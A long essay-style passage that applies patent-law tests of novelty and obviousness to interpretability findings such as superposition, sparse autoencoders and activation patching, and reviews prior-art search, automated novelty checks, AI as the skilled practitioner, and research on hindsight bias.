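In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated how neurons might represent four shapes in four colours. A code with one neuron for each coloured shape needs 16 neurons, and a code with one for each shape and one for each colour needs eight. A binary code needs only four, since four bits can represent 16 items, but it works for only one object at a time. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that researchers had used the word "distributed" for two different things: composition, in which separate features such as "green" and "square" represent an object, and superposition, in which a code represents more items than it has neurons.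 In a fourth code of Thorpe's, two neurons firing together stand for green, which Olah counts as colours in superposition. Olah does not claim to be the first to draw this distinction. Thorpe designed these codes by hand, so they do not predict which code a network would learn.

In a 2012 review, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged researchers to build representations that "disentangle the factors of variation" in data. In an entangled representation, one neuron mixes several factors, which is close to what interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. This similarity was the basis of Casper's complaint that superposition was less novel than it looked. But a representation can be entangled without superposition. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so each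 feature can be recovered exactly. There is no superposition until a third feature is added in the same plane, where it must overlap with at least one of the others. Elhage and colleagues define a representation as being in superposition if the matrix $W^T W$ is not invertible. This matrix is invertible for the two perpendicular features, where it is the identity matrix, but never for three features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues add that work on disentanglement often assumes a few important factors, such as lighting and rotation, rather than a great many rare ones.

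Sanjeev Arora and colleagues came much closer in 2016. They studied embeddings of single words and proposed that the embedding of a word with several senses is a superposition of one vector per sense. They extended this to a large set of "atoms of discourse", only a few of which contribute to any one word. Because they worked with real text, they had no complete list of true features to check their results against.

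Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics and signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. If at most *k* of *n* entries are non-zero, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as $k \log(n/k)$. For 10 non-zero entries out of 10,000, this is about 69, multiplied by a constant. As conditions change, recovery switches abruptly from almost always working to almost always failing. Elhage and colleagues list several differences from their own setting. A compressed sensing algorithm can use any amount of computation, while their network has only one layer to rebuild the list. Compressed sensing requires a measurement matrix with special properties, while their network learns its own and may ignore some features. Their features also differ in importance. Their network has abrupt switches too, and they found the resemblance suspicious. They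 could not immediately connect the two, since one concerns the recovery of a whole list and the other concerns what happens to a single feature.

| Element | Thorpe | Bengio | Arora | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One neuron, several features | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. More features than dimensions | Yes, in codes designed by hand | No | Yes, for word senses | Yes, for signals |
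| 3. Works because few are active at once | Implied | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Small networks learn it from artificial features | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Rarity and importance decide, with abrupt switches | No | No | No | Partly: switches, but no importance |
| 6. Regular shapes | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Computation on shared features | No | No | No | No |

No column contains every element, so none of these sources anticipates the whole paper. But Arora and colleagues would anticipate a claim that only elements 2 and 3 are new, for word embeddings, and they used the same name. The charge of renaming is therefore fair for the idea of superposition alone, though entanglement is the wrong source to cite. It doesn't apply to elements 4 and 5, a demonstration and a testable rule that the earlier work lacks.

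Element 6 is only partly new, because mathematicians already knew the shapes. They call three evenly spaced directions in a plane the Mercedes-Benz frame, and Elhage and colleagues point out that several of the other shapes solve the Thomson problem, a classic puzzle about spreading points over a sphere. The new observation is that training produces these shapes, though Elhage and colleagues warn that this may partly be a quirk of the toy model. For element 7, a judge should also search the literature on vector symbolic architectures, models from theoretical neuroscience that compute with overlapping vectors. These comparisons don't settle whether large language models use superposition.

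### A shorter chart for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a method, so the chart compares procedures. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an algorithm could learn a dictionary of elements and build patches of natural images from a few of them, which is called sparse coding. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders from that paper through further work in 2000 and 2006 to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, which already use the name "sparse autoencoder". In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google.

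| Element | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Yun and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The data are a language model's activations | No, image patches | Yes |
| Each item is a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary | Yes | Yes |
| Learning uses no labels | Yes | Yes |
| A trained encoder finds the directions in one pass | No | No |
| People interpret a direction by the texts that activate it | No, they looked at it as an image | Yes |

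Yun and colleagues disclosed everything except the encoder. Their algorithm solved a small optimization problem for every activation, whereas an encoder finds the directions with one multiplication and a simple cut-off. Speed matters because, as Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022, applying sparse coding to a large language model could mean factorizing a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. Ng's notes described the encoder but did not apply it to a language model. The combination was therefore new in the strict sense, and its originality depends on whether joining the two was obvious.

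Findings made with the method need a separate chart from the method itself. In a comment published with the toy models paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder recovered artificial features almost exactly, but that their first results on a small language model were inconclusive. Later work gave evidence that the method finds interpretable directions in much larger models. That is a separate claim, and the 1996 paper does not anticipate it.

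### Searching across vocabularies

The first version of "Toy Models of Superposition" gave two origins for the idea of superposition but left out a paper by Arora et al. The 16 authors had missed it, although it came from a neighbouring field and used the same word. In the current version, they call it the earliest reference they know of and thank two readers for pointing out related work.

A case from medicine shows how badly a search can fail when it stays within one field. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a method by Mary Tai for measuring the total area under a glucose curve. After a patient drinks a sugar solution, doctors measure blood glucose at intervals, and the area under the curve summarizes the response. Tai's method divides the area into strips, treats each as a trapezoid and adds them up:

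$$\text{Area} = \sum_i (t_{i+1} - t_i)\,\frac{y_i + y_{i+1}}{2}$$

For hourly glucose readings of 5, 9 and 7, Tai's method averages each adjacent pair and adds the results, giving 7 + 8 = 15. This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus, and other researchers soon wrote to the journal to say so. Tai had engaged with earlier work in the field by comparing the method with other formulas for glucose curves, but the closest prior art was in mathematics textbooks, which a search for "glucose" would not have found.

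Patent law gives a reason to search outside the paper's own field, because the obviousness test presumes that a skilled practitioner knows work from the same field and any other work reasonably pertinent to the same problem. For interpretability, the most useful places to search are neuroscience, signal processing, causal inference and older NLP. There are at least three ways to search them without relying on the paper's own terms.

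**Search by equation.** The toy models paper defines a quantity called feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is the direction $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The authors noticed that when features are packed efficiently, these fractions add up to roughly the number of dimensions. In a comment on the paper, Fred Zhang, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, connected the formula to the leverage score, an older measure of how much one row contributes to a matrix. Leverage scores always add up to the matrix's rank, which explains the pattern. For three evenly spaced directions in a plane, both measures give ⅔ each, for a total of 2. But for the two directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each leverage score is 1 and each dimensionality is about 0.74. Feature dimensionality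 is therefore closely related to the leverage score, but it is not the same measure renamed.

To search by experimental design, the judge describes what the experimenters changed and measured, without mentioning neural networks. Searching for "Replace one intermediate value and see how the result changes" leads to causal mediation analysis, a technique from causal inference that Vig and colleagues brought to language models in 2020. Searching for "Train a classifier on hidden states to predict a property of the sentence" leads to the older NLP work on probes.

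One way to find earlier work is to search for the problem that the finding solves. Superposition solves the problem of fitting many rarely used signals into a few channels. Signal-processing engineers and neuroscientists have met the same problem, and some neuroscientists have proposed that brain areas compress sparse messages to send them along a limited number of nerve fibres. A relevant result often supplies terms for the next search. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that the same topic is called sparse coding in neuroscience, dictionary learning in computer science and sparse frame design in mathematics.

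Searching several fields can also support a claim of novelty. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Everything he used was public, but no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome, so no single source anticipated his hypothesis.

A search can't prove that nothing earlier exists, so a judge should record which fields and descriptions the search covered and conclude only that no anticipating source turned up there. Anyone who doubts the verdict can then see what hasn't been searched.

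### How well automated checks work

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume plagiarism in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers and look for the source. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and a 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier papers. The experts gave 18 documents a 4 or 5. After contacting the earlier papers' authors, Gupta and Pruthi could confirm 12 of these cases, or 24% of the 50 documents.

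Most of the proposals came from a system built by Si and colleagues, which searches for similar papers and discards any proposal that matches one too closely. That check removed only about 1% of proposals, and all the documents that scored 5 had passed a check of this kind. Gupta and Pruthi also had a language model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, and concluded that the automated detectors they tried were inadequate. Their experts saw no proposals written by people. Readers who expect plagiarism might find a good deal of it in those proposals too, so the 24% does not show that AI copies more than human researchers do.

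Comparing a claim with a source is hard even after someone has found the right source. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) gave models a patent claim and the passages that an examiner had cited against it. The best model reached 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With the claim alone, the best reached 73%. The cited passages seem to have hindered the models, which did better by relying on the claim's style. The models were from 2024 or earlier, but one of the paper's authors also got only 12 of 20 cases right.

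In their audit of novelty checks, Liu and colleagues used a newer model and got much better results. Their program, ClaimNov, caught 97% of the disguised copies and rejected only 1.5% of 400 AI-generated ideas that contained something researchers later published. An adapted version of the check by Si and colleagues caught every copy, but it was of little use because it rejected nearly everything, including 96% of those ideas and most of the copies even when the original was missing from the papers it searched.

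The audit also supports the patent rule that one old element does not make a whole claim old. When Liu and colleagues changed ClaimNov to reject any proposal with a central claim that was already known, its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 56.8%. Under its normal rule, it accepted 91 of the 100 novel proposals that contained one old contribution. Two other checks accepted all 100, but one had caught only 85 of the 380 copies and the other had caught none.

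ClaimNov was much worse at identifying the source of the old contribution. It ranked the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 proposals, while a standard keyword search did so for 74. For now, a judge would do better to find candidate sources with ordinary search and use a program like ClaimNov to compare them element by element.

### Mass-produced prior art

Some organizations publish machine-written text to stop other people from getting patents. Yordy described two, All Prior Art and Cloem, which rearranged the language of existing patents into huge numbers of new descriptions. Most were grammatical nonsense, but a few might describe an invention that somebody makes later. Yordy thought courts would probably not count these texts as prior art, because they were too hard to find, but worried that better technology would change this. Yordy proposed no longer presuming that such texts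 are enabling, and counting a text only if a person or the AI itself had conceived of the invention it describes.

Nonsense in machine-generated text is no longer much of an obstacle. To build their test, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 3,000 research proposals from the abstracts of 30 published papers. Another model classified 407 of the proposals as containing a contribution absent from the closest earlier papers but present in later ones. If somebody had posted all 3,000 online, critics could have searched them for a match to almost any new paper in the area.

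A proposal that describes a method in enough detail to carry it out could fairly anticipate a later claim to that method, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This doesn't extend to claims about phenomena and mechanisms, because a proposal reports no result. If one machine-written proposal predicts that larger models have more polysemantic neurons and another predicts that they have fewer, one of them may well be right, but nobody could have learned which from the proposals.

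## Asking what a skilled practitioner would have done next

No single source in the chart for sparse autoencoders contained every element, so the method was new. To decide whether it was also obvious, a judge has to ask what a hypothetical practitioner of ordinary skill would have done next. The answer depends heavily on what the judge assumes this practitioner has read and how inventive they are.

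### Building the practitioner

The EPO's *Person skilled in the art*, part of its guidelines for examiners, defines the practitioner as someone with average knowledge and ability who has access to all the prior art and can carry out the field's routine experiments. No real researcher fits that description. A gifted researcher may have missed half the literature and still had an idea that the practitioner would never have had. A team's ignorance of an earlier paper makes no difference to obviousness, because the practitioner is assumed to have read it.

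American patent examiners decide the level of skill case by case. The USPTO's instructions to its staff, *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), list five factors: the problems people in the field encounter, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of people who work in the field. In a case about car pedals, one court defined the skilled practitioner as someone with an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering, or similar experience, and familiarity with pedal systems. In *The Struggling Hypothetical*, an article on patents for drugs that companies develop with AI, Ni (2026) writes that courts in drug cases commonly expect a PhD or a medical degree together with research experience.

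In interpretability, the skilled practitioner could reasonably be a doctoral student who has trained probes and run interventions on open models, and who reads forum posts as well as conference papers. Because the field moves fast, someone with ordinary skill in 2026 knows many things that nobody knew in early 2022, and a judge assessing a 2022 paper has to disregard them.

Lawyers call the work that the practitioner is presumed to know "analogous art". Under the American tests in Jones Day's *Reference Reasonably Pertinent to One Problem Deemed Analogous Art*, this includes any source from the inventor's own field, whatever problem it addresses, and sources from other fields that are reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem.

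In *Donner v. Pro Stage*, Donner challenged Pro Stage's patent on a board for mounting guitar effects pedals by citing an older document about electrical relays. According to Mondaq's *No Shortcuts to the Reasonable Pertinence Analysis in the Analogous Art Inquiry*, nobody disputed that the fields were different, so the case depended on whether the relay document was pertinent to the guitar inventor's problem. The patent office's appeal board found that Donner had not shown that it was, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, vacated the board's decision. By the same pertinence test, compressed sensing is analogous art for superposition, because both concern fitting many rarely active signals into a few channels.

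The EPO expects practitioners to look in neighbouring and general technical fields, but in remote fields only if something prompts them to. Mary Tai's glucose formula would fail this test because calculus is one of the most general technical fields.

European patent law sometimes treats the skilled practitioner as a team. Under the case law excerpted in xepc.eu's *Competent skilled person*, this makes sense when different parts of a problem need experts from different areas. An EPO board also noted that when a new technology is about to spread into a traditional field, companies commonly put people from both areas in one development team. American judges accept teams too, but they want evidence. Ni cites a 2025 case about a medical treatment in which the challenger wanted a practitioner with both an engineering degree and a medical one. The patent office's board refused because the challenger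 had offered no explanation or evidence for the combination.

### The adjustable pedal

The Supreme Court set out the modern American approach in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007; full text published by WIPO), a case about accelerator pedals. Teleflex held the rights to a pedal that shorter drivers could slide towards them. An electronic sensor on a fixed pivot sent the pedal's position to the computer that controlled the engine.

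Each part of Teleflex's claim was old. Asano's patent showed a sliding pedal with a fixed pivot, and another patent put an electronic sensor on a pedal's pivot. Smith's patent advised mounting the sensor on a part that does not move, to protect its wires. Rixon's sliding pedal, which had its sensor in the footpad, was known to chafe the sensor's wires. The patent office had rejected a broader version of Teleflex's claim as an obvious combination, then allowed the version with a fixed pivot without having seen Asano's patent.

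The trial court found the claim obvious, but the appeals court disagreed. It required a specific "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" to combine the sources, a rule meant to guard against hindsight. Asano was trying to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant, while Teleflex's inventor wanted something smaller and cheaper, so the appeals court saw no reason for a designer with the second goal to start from Asano's design.

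The Supreme Court reversed this decision. Computers were taking over engine control, so designers needed electronic pedals regardless of what Asano had been trying to do. A designer who started from Asano's pedal only had to decide where to put the sensor, and the other patents suggested the pivot. The Court described the practitioner as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can fit several sources together like the pieces of a puzzle.

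In the opinion, the Court also explains when a combination does more than its parts would do separately. In an earlier case, an inventor had put a radiant-heat burner on a paving machine. The patent failed because the burner and the machine each worked just as it would have on its own. In another, Adams had built a battery that used water instead of acid and had unusual electrodes. Earlier documents had warned of risks in using such electrodes, but the battery worked unexpectedly well, and the Court upheld the patent.

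Under the Court's ruling, a judge who finds a combination of old parts obvious must state why the practitioner would have put them together in that way. Klarquist quotes a later decision against imagining a practitioner with exactly two documents on the table. Real practitioners have many documents to choose from, so the judge has to explain why they would have picked those two.

One possible reason is that the combination was "obvious to try". This applies when people need a solution and have a finite number of identified, predictable options. In a case involving Uber, there were two known places to plot a vehicle's position on a map, the server or the user's device, so choosing either was obvious. The argument fails if the practitioner would have had to vary every parameter blindly, or had only general guidance about a promising new area. The practitioner must also have had a reasonable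 expectation of success, which doesn't require certainty but does require more than hope.

Under these rules, the sparse autoencoder was probably obvious as a method. Anyone who wanted to analyse billions of tokens had a reason to replace the slow algorithm of Yun and colleagues with the encoder in Ng's notes, and could predict that the result would be faster. Nobody could have been nearly as confident that the directions it found would make sense to people, since the first results on a small language model were inconclusive.

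### The European steps

The EPO reaches similar answers with the problem-solution approach, which begins from the closest earlier work. According to *Objective assessment of inventive step*, in the EPO's digest of case law, the examiner works out what the new thing achieves compared with that work before stating the problem. The problem is then how to achieve that result starting from the earlier work.

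The closest work is normally a single source that has a similar purpose and needs the fewest changes to reach the invention. There may be several good starting points. Under the EPO's *Determination of the closest prior art*, an invention that is obvious from any feasible starting point lacks an inventive step, even if it looks harder to reach from another. Likewise, if critics say a finding is a small step from probing, the research team doesn't answer them by showing that it is a large step from saliency maps.

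The EPO's *Formulation of the objective technical problem* requires the problem to be stated without any pointer to the solution. For example, the problem could be "How can an electronic pedal avoid chafed wires?" but not "How can a sensor on the pivot avoid chafed wires?", which includes part of the solution. The problem may differ from the one the applicant described if the search turned up closer work than the applicant knew about. If nothing shows that the invention improves on that work, the examiner restates the problem as merely finding an alternative.

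At the last stage, under the EPO's *Could-would approach*, a change is obvious only if the prior art would have prompted the practitioner, at least implicitly, to make it in the expectation of some advantage. It isn't enough that the practitioner could have made it. However, an invention reached through many steps is still obvious if each step was obvious in turn.

### Working the steps on activation patching

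Activation patching makes a good test case because three groups published versions of it within about two years.

Vig and colleagues took their method from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In 2020 they used it to study gender bias. The researcher gives a model the prompt "The nurse said that" and notes the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. The researcher then runs the model with "man" in place of "nurse", records the value of one neuron, and inserts that value into the original run. If the odds of "he" rise from 0.25 to 0.30 (invented figures), the effect through that neuron is 0.30 / 0.25 − 1, or 20%.

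Geiger and colleagues wanted to test hypotheses about a model's reasoning. In their interchange interventions, the researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "add the numbers in the brackets, then multiply". The researcher then swaps in an activation from another input and checks whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts. Potts's arithmetic example works this way.

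In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study how a model recalls facts. It takes three runs:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation from the clean run.

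The measure is the probability that returns:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If noise cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.4, that activation has an effect of 0.3. Repeating the restoration run for every layer and token maps where the information travels.

Vig's method is the natural starting point because it has the same purpose, finding which components carry an effect, and Meng and colleagues cited it as the basis of theirs. Causal tracing differs from it in three ways. It damages the subject with noise instead of changing a word, it restores a clean value to a damaged run instead of putting an altered value into an intact one, and it covers every layer at every token.

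The most tangible effect of the noise is convenience. A researcher who swaps "Space Needle" for another landmark has to find one that splits into the same number of tokens, or the positions in the two runs won't line up. Noise works on any subject. Whether it locates information more accurately is less clear. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that noise and word replacement can give different results, and they recommended replacement because noise may push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Later evidence like theirs can be used to show what a change achieved, but not that the change was obvious.

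The restated problem is therefore the modest one of finding which activations carry information about a sentence's subject without writing a matched second sentence each time. A practitioner could delete the subject, blank it out or add noise to it. These were all familiar ways to remove information, so noise was obvious to try, with a reasonable expectation of success. Restoring a clean value is the same copying operation in the opposite direction, and mapping every position means repeating it. An NLP researcher who knew Vig's paper would probably have arrived at causal tracing when studying facts instead of gender.

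Meng and colleagues' finding was less obvious than the method they used. Restoring activations had a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the "Needle" in "Space Needle". Averaged over about a thousand facts, restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability, compared with 1.6 for attention. A practitioner had some reason to suspect the MLP layers, because Geva and colleagues had argued in 2021 that such layers work like key-value memories, but that work did not single out the subject's last token.

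Under patent law's "obvious to try" test, a designer who tries an obvious option and gets the expected result has invented nothing. The test needs adjusting here because an obvious experiment can produce a result nobody could have predicted, and that result is the contribution. So the test for a phenomenon or a mechanism is mainly whether the practitioner would have predicted the result, not whether they would have run the experiment.

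### Changing the practitioner

The analysis so far assumed an NLP researcher in early 2022. The answer is different for Vig's own step in 2020, even judged by the same kind of researcher. NLP researchers knew about probes and attention maps, but few knew mediation analysis, and it is doubtful that anything in their own literature would have prompted them to use it. A strict reading of the analogous art rule weakens this argument, since mediation analysis is plainly pertinent to the problem of how an effect travels through a system. But pertinence alone would not have given researchers a reason to choose it from among many other sources.

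A causal-inference specialist would have found the idea behind Vig's paper easy, but might have struggled to choose the components. In medicine, nobody can give a patient a new drug while holding one protein at exactly the level it would have had without the drug. A few lines of code do the equivalent in a neural network, which makes it an almost ideal case for mediation analysis. The noise in causal tracing might have puzzled the specialist, because mediation analysis compares two definite values of a cause, such as "nurse" and "man", and random noise is not obviously a value of anything. The specialist could have used noise but would more likely have swapped one word for the other.

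| Step | NLP researcher | Causal-inference specialist | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis on a language model (Vig, 2020) | Probably not obvious | Obvious in concept | Probably obvious |
| Noise in place of a changed word (Meng, 2022) | Obvious | Probably not obvious | Obvious |
| Strong effect at the subject's last token (Meng, 2022) | Not obvious | Not obvious | Not obvious |

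If the skilled practitioner is assumed to be a mixed team, both methods look like ordinary progress, so a critic who wants to belittle them has an incentive to assume one. The critic should have to show that such teams were normal at the time. Vig's co-authors included a statistician, but using the inventors' own team as the standard would be circular, because assembling it may have been the clever part. A count of NLP papers from 2018 and 2019 with co-authors from causal inference would be better evidence.

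The last row of the table does not change. More reading and a wider circle of colleagues help less when a finding depends on what a trained network turns out to contain.

### A machine of ordinary skill

All three practitioners so far are people. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the law professor Ryan Abbott argued that this will have to change. The practitioner is assumed to have the ordinary tools of the field, so once inventive software is one of those tools, the standard should become a person using it, and eventually the software itself. Such software can take in the entire prior art and is capable of innovation. As it improves, patents become harder to get, until inventions that would impress anyone today count as obvious.

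In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a health technology case, the US Federal Circuit took a step in this direction by accepting a practitioner who could apply machine learning generally, beyond the particular uses that earlier documents described. The European Patent Office has been more cautious. Two of its boards have held that a chatbot's answers do not show what a skilled person would have understood, partly because nobody knows what data the chatbot was trained on or whether that data postdates the invention.

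Ni agrees that the practitioner should have AI tools but thinks they could set the bar for inventiveness too high or too low. It may be too high because the practitioner knows every public document and can use every public model. It may be too low because the law excludes confidential material. A drug company with private data and a private model may easily find a molecule that would surprise a practitioner with only public tools. Interpretability has the same problem when a company studies its own unreleased models, because outsiders may see a leap in a result that anyone with access would have noticed next.

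Ni also doubts that anyone can say what an average model would do. Small changes to a model's settings or training data can alter its performance considerably, and the same instructions can produce different answers.

Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, accepts that machines will make many inventions obvious, but not all. Perritt distinguishes methodical experiment, like Thomas Edison's, from sudden insight, like Nikola Tesla's. Machines excel at methodical experiment but, in Perritt's view, cannot have sudden insights, so inventions that come from insight will remain patentable.

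This reply is weaker than Abbott's argument. The claim that machines cannot have insights is a prediction about software that each new model could disprove. The distinction between insight and methodical work also fits badly with the American statute, which says that how somebody made an invention does not count against it. The test is whether a skilled practitioner would have reached the same result, and methodical work may well have soon produced what came to someone in a flash of insight. The distinction would be perverse in interpretability, where most findings, such as the map of where factual information moves through a model, come from methodical experiments.

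Perritt also had Anthropic's Claude, a chatbot, assess the obviousness of an existing patent and of William Shockley's ideas for two kinds of transistor, and used AI to help develop a drone that detects predators. Perritt rates Claude's analyses as near the level of a patent examiner's. That rating may be right about how well Claude handles the legal steps, but the transistor trial is unavoidably flawed as a test of what was obvious. Claude's training data covers transistors, so Claude cannot stand in for an engineer of the 1940s.

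An older model avoids this flaw for recent inventions. In *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, an article written with the help of an AI system, patent attorneys Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues suggest how this might work at the EPO. Anyone can archive an open model such as Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, and give it the restated problem from an application filed later. If the model proposes the claimed solution, that is some evidence that the solution was obvious.

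They see several difficulties. Somebody has to decide how many times to run the model and whether one hit in a hundred is enough. The model may also suggest something plausible that nobody could carry out. Their subtlest objection is that the problem given to the model comes from hindsight, because an examiner can only formulate it after seeing the invention. A model that answers a well-chosen question has had help that no one had at the time. The human practitioner, whose answer is only a judge's opinion, gets the same help, but the model's output looks like the result of an experiment.

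### When a model fails to find the answer

Suppose somebody runs this kind of test on a training method instead of a patent. They ask a model to invent a method that performs as well as a recent human one it has not seen, and they give it a generous budget for experiments. The model's method achieves only a small part of the human method's gain. A newer model that already knows of the human method does better but still falls short.

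By Abbott's standard, this would count in favour of the human method. If the first model is the skilled practitioner, it had the problem, a budget and a reason to look, and did not find the method. That failure would also count against the idea that everything is already obvious to a machine.

But the score measures performance, so it doesn't by itself show whether the idea was obvious. The first model could have thought of the right method and implemented it badly, or got its small gain from a different method. The newer model's result would make this a serious worry, because that model knew of the method and still fell short, so some of the difficulty must lie in carrying it out. To find out which happened, somebody would have to check whether the first model's proposals included the human idea.

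Such a test also leaves out researchers of ordinary skill. A model can be better than most researchers at one task and worse at another, so its failure may only mean that it lacked some skill that a competent doctoral student has. If twenty such students worked on the same problem with the same budget and none found the method, the case for an inventive step would be much stronger. The method would be obvious if half of them found it, even if the model did badly.

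Even if a model finds the method on its first attempt, the method may not have been obvious. The model may have succeeded because it has read more than any practitioner or because it is more inventive than an ordinary one. Patent law allows the extra knowledge but not the extra inventiveness. Abbott would drop the limit on inventiveness once such models are standard equipment. They were not in 2022, so the limit still applies to a paper from that year.

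## Guarding against hindsight

To decide what a practitioner would have predicted in 2022, a judge has to set aside how the experiments turned out. People do this badly because knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias.

### Knowing the ending

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that said which of four possible outcomes had occurred, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four got false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

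Students who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told nothing. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reports of unlikely outcomes raised the estimates most, so hindsight may be especially unfair to research teams with surprising results.

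Fischhoff then told new students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The average gain was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome had to guess what other students had answered without knowing it, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. A judge in a patent case has a similar task, and must work out what somebody else would have thought without knowing the answer.

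Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on the bias, in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful direct replication of Fischhoff's work, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The successful one repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. Because other researchers have found the bias so widely, the two failures give more reason to doubt its exact size than its existence.

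### Mock jurors and patents

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, brought this design to patent law. Mock jurors read about a technical problem and the earlier solutions to it, then judged whether an answer would have been obvious. Half also read one sentence describing the actual invention. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without a personal coach, and the invention was a ball marked with finger positions. The other was how to make fishing lures taste salty, and the invention was to mix salt into the plastic.

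| Scenario | Called it obvious without seeing the invention | Called it obvious after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball, first study | 24% | 76% |
| Baseball, two identical studies combined | 34% | 71% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

The combined baseball figures and the lure figures come from Mandel's later summary in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016). *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) reports the first baseball study and gives 59% instead of 54% for the lure.

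Mandel gave some jurors instructions, based on ones that real courts use, that described hindsight bias and told them to avoid it. Neither these instructions nor the *Graham* inquiries made a significant difference. The jurors could not rely on their own confidence either. According to the patent blogger Peter Zura (2006), in *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?*, those who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than those who judged without knowing it.

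Research on negligence cases has mostly found the same. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should take, or should have taken, precautions against a flood, and a procedure meant to reduce hindsight bias failed. A warning may work better if it comes before the evidence. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* describes a test with 132 mock jurors in which a warning given then did reduce the bias. A judge of research should therefore read the warning before the paper, although a single test is weak evidence.

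Lunney and Johnson dispute Mandel's interpretation. They point out that the two groups answered different questions, one about whether some solution was obvious and the other about whether this particular solution was. They also argue that jurors with only a page of background could reasonably infer something about the problem's difficulty from the answer. And since bias means distance from the truth, calling either group biased requires knowing how obvious the marked baseball really was.

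The first objection is a good one and makes the size of Mandel's effect uncertain, but it doesn't apply to Fischhoff, whose groups all rated the same four outcomes. The argument about learning also doesn't explain why students who had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome still gave it too high a probability. They may have learned something real about colonial wars, but they were asked what they would have said without that knowledge.

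### What the law has tried

For years the main American safeguard against hindsight was the teaching-suggestion-motivation test, which required some earlier prompt to combine old sources. Critics complained that the Federal Circuit accepted only written prompts and ignored practitioners' unwritten knowledge. *Patent Law Viewed Through an Evidentiary Lens* (Cotropia, 2006) found that the court did accept unwritten knowledge, but only when the testimony was detailed, and required more detail for more complex technology. Cotropia thought this prevented some false findings of obviousness at the risk of allowing patents on some obvious inventions.

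The Supreme Court loosened the test in the pedal case, *KSR*, because it considered the Federal Circuit's version too rigid. The Court noted, in passages collected by Klarquist, that market demand often drives a design before anyone discusses it in print, so someone may have had a reason to act even if no document records it. Courts may now find that reason in common sense or the needs of the industry.

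Before the decision, Mandel had tested the stricter rule on mock jurors in *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007). The rule did not measurably reduce their hindsight bias, but it did not lead them to protect obvious inventions either. Mandel recommended keeping it because the bias was a proven problem and overcorrection was only suspected.

Court records show how much the standard for obviousness has changed. Lunney and Johnson calculate that obviousness was the reason for about 65% of patent holders' losses in infringement suits from the 1940s to 1982, under 15% on average from 1984 to 2001, and under 5% in 2005. After *KSR* the share rose to nearly 20%. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, also found a substantial increase after *KSR*, larger in the trial courts than in the Federal Circuit. Mandel's 2016 data suggest that both later moved back towards their earlier practice.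 These figures can't show which period's standard was right, because nobody has an independent count of the inventions that really were obvious.

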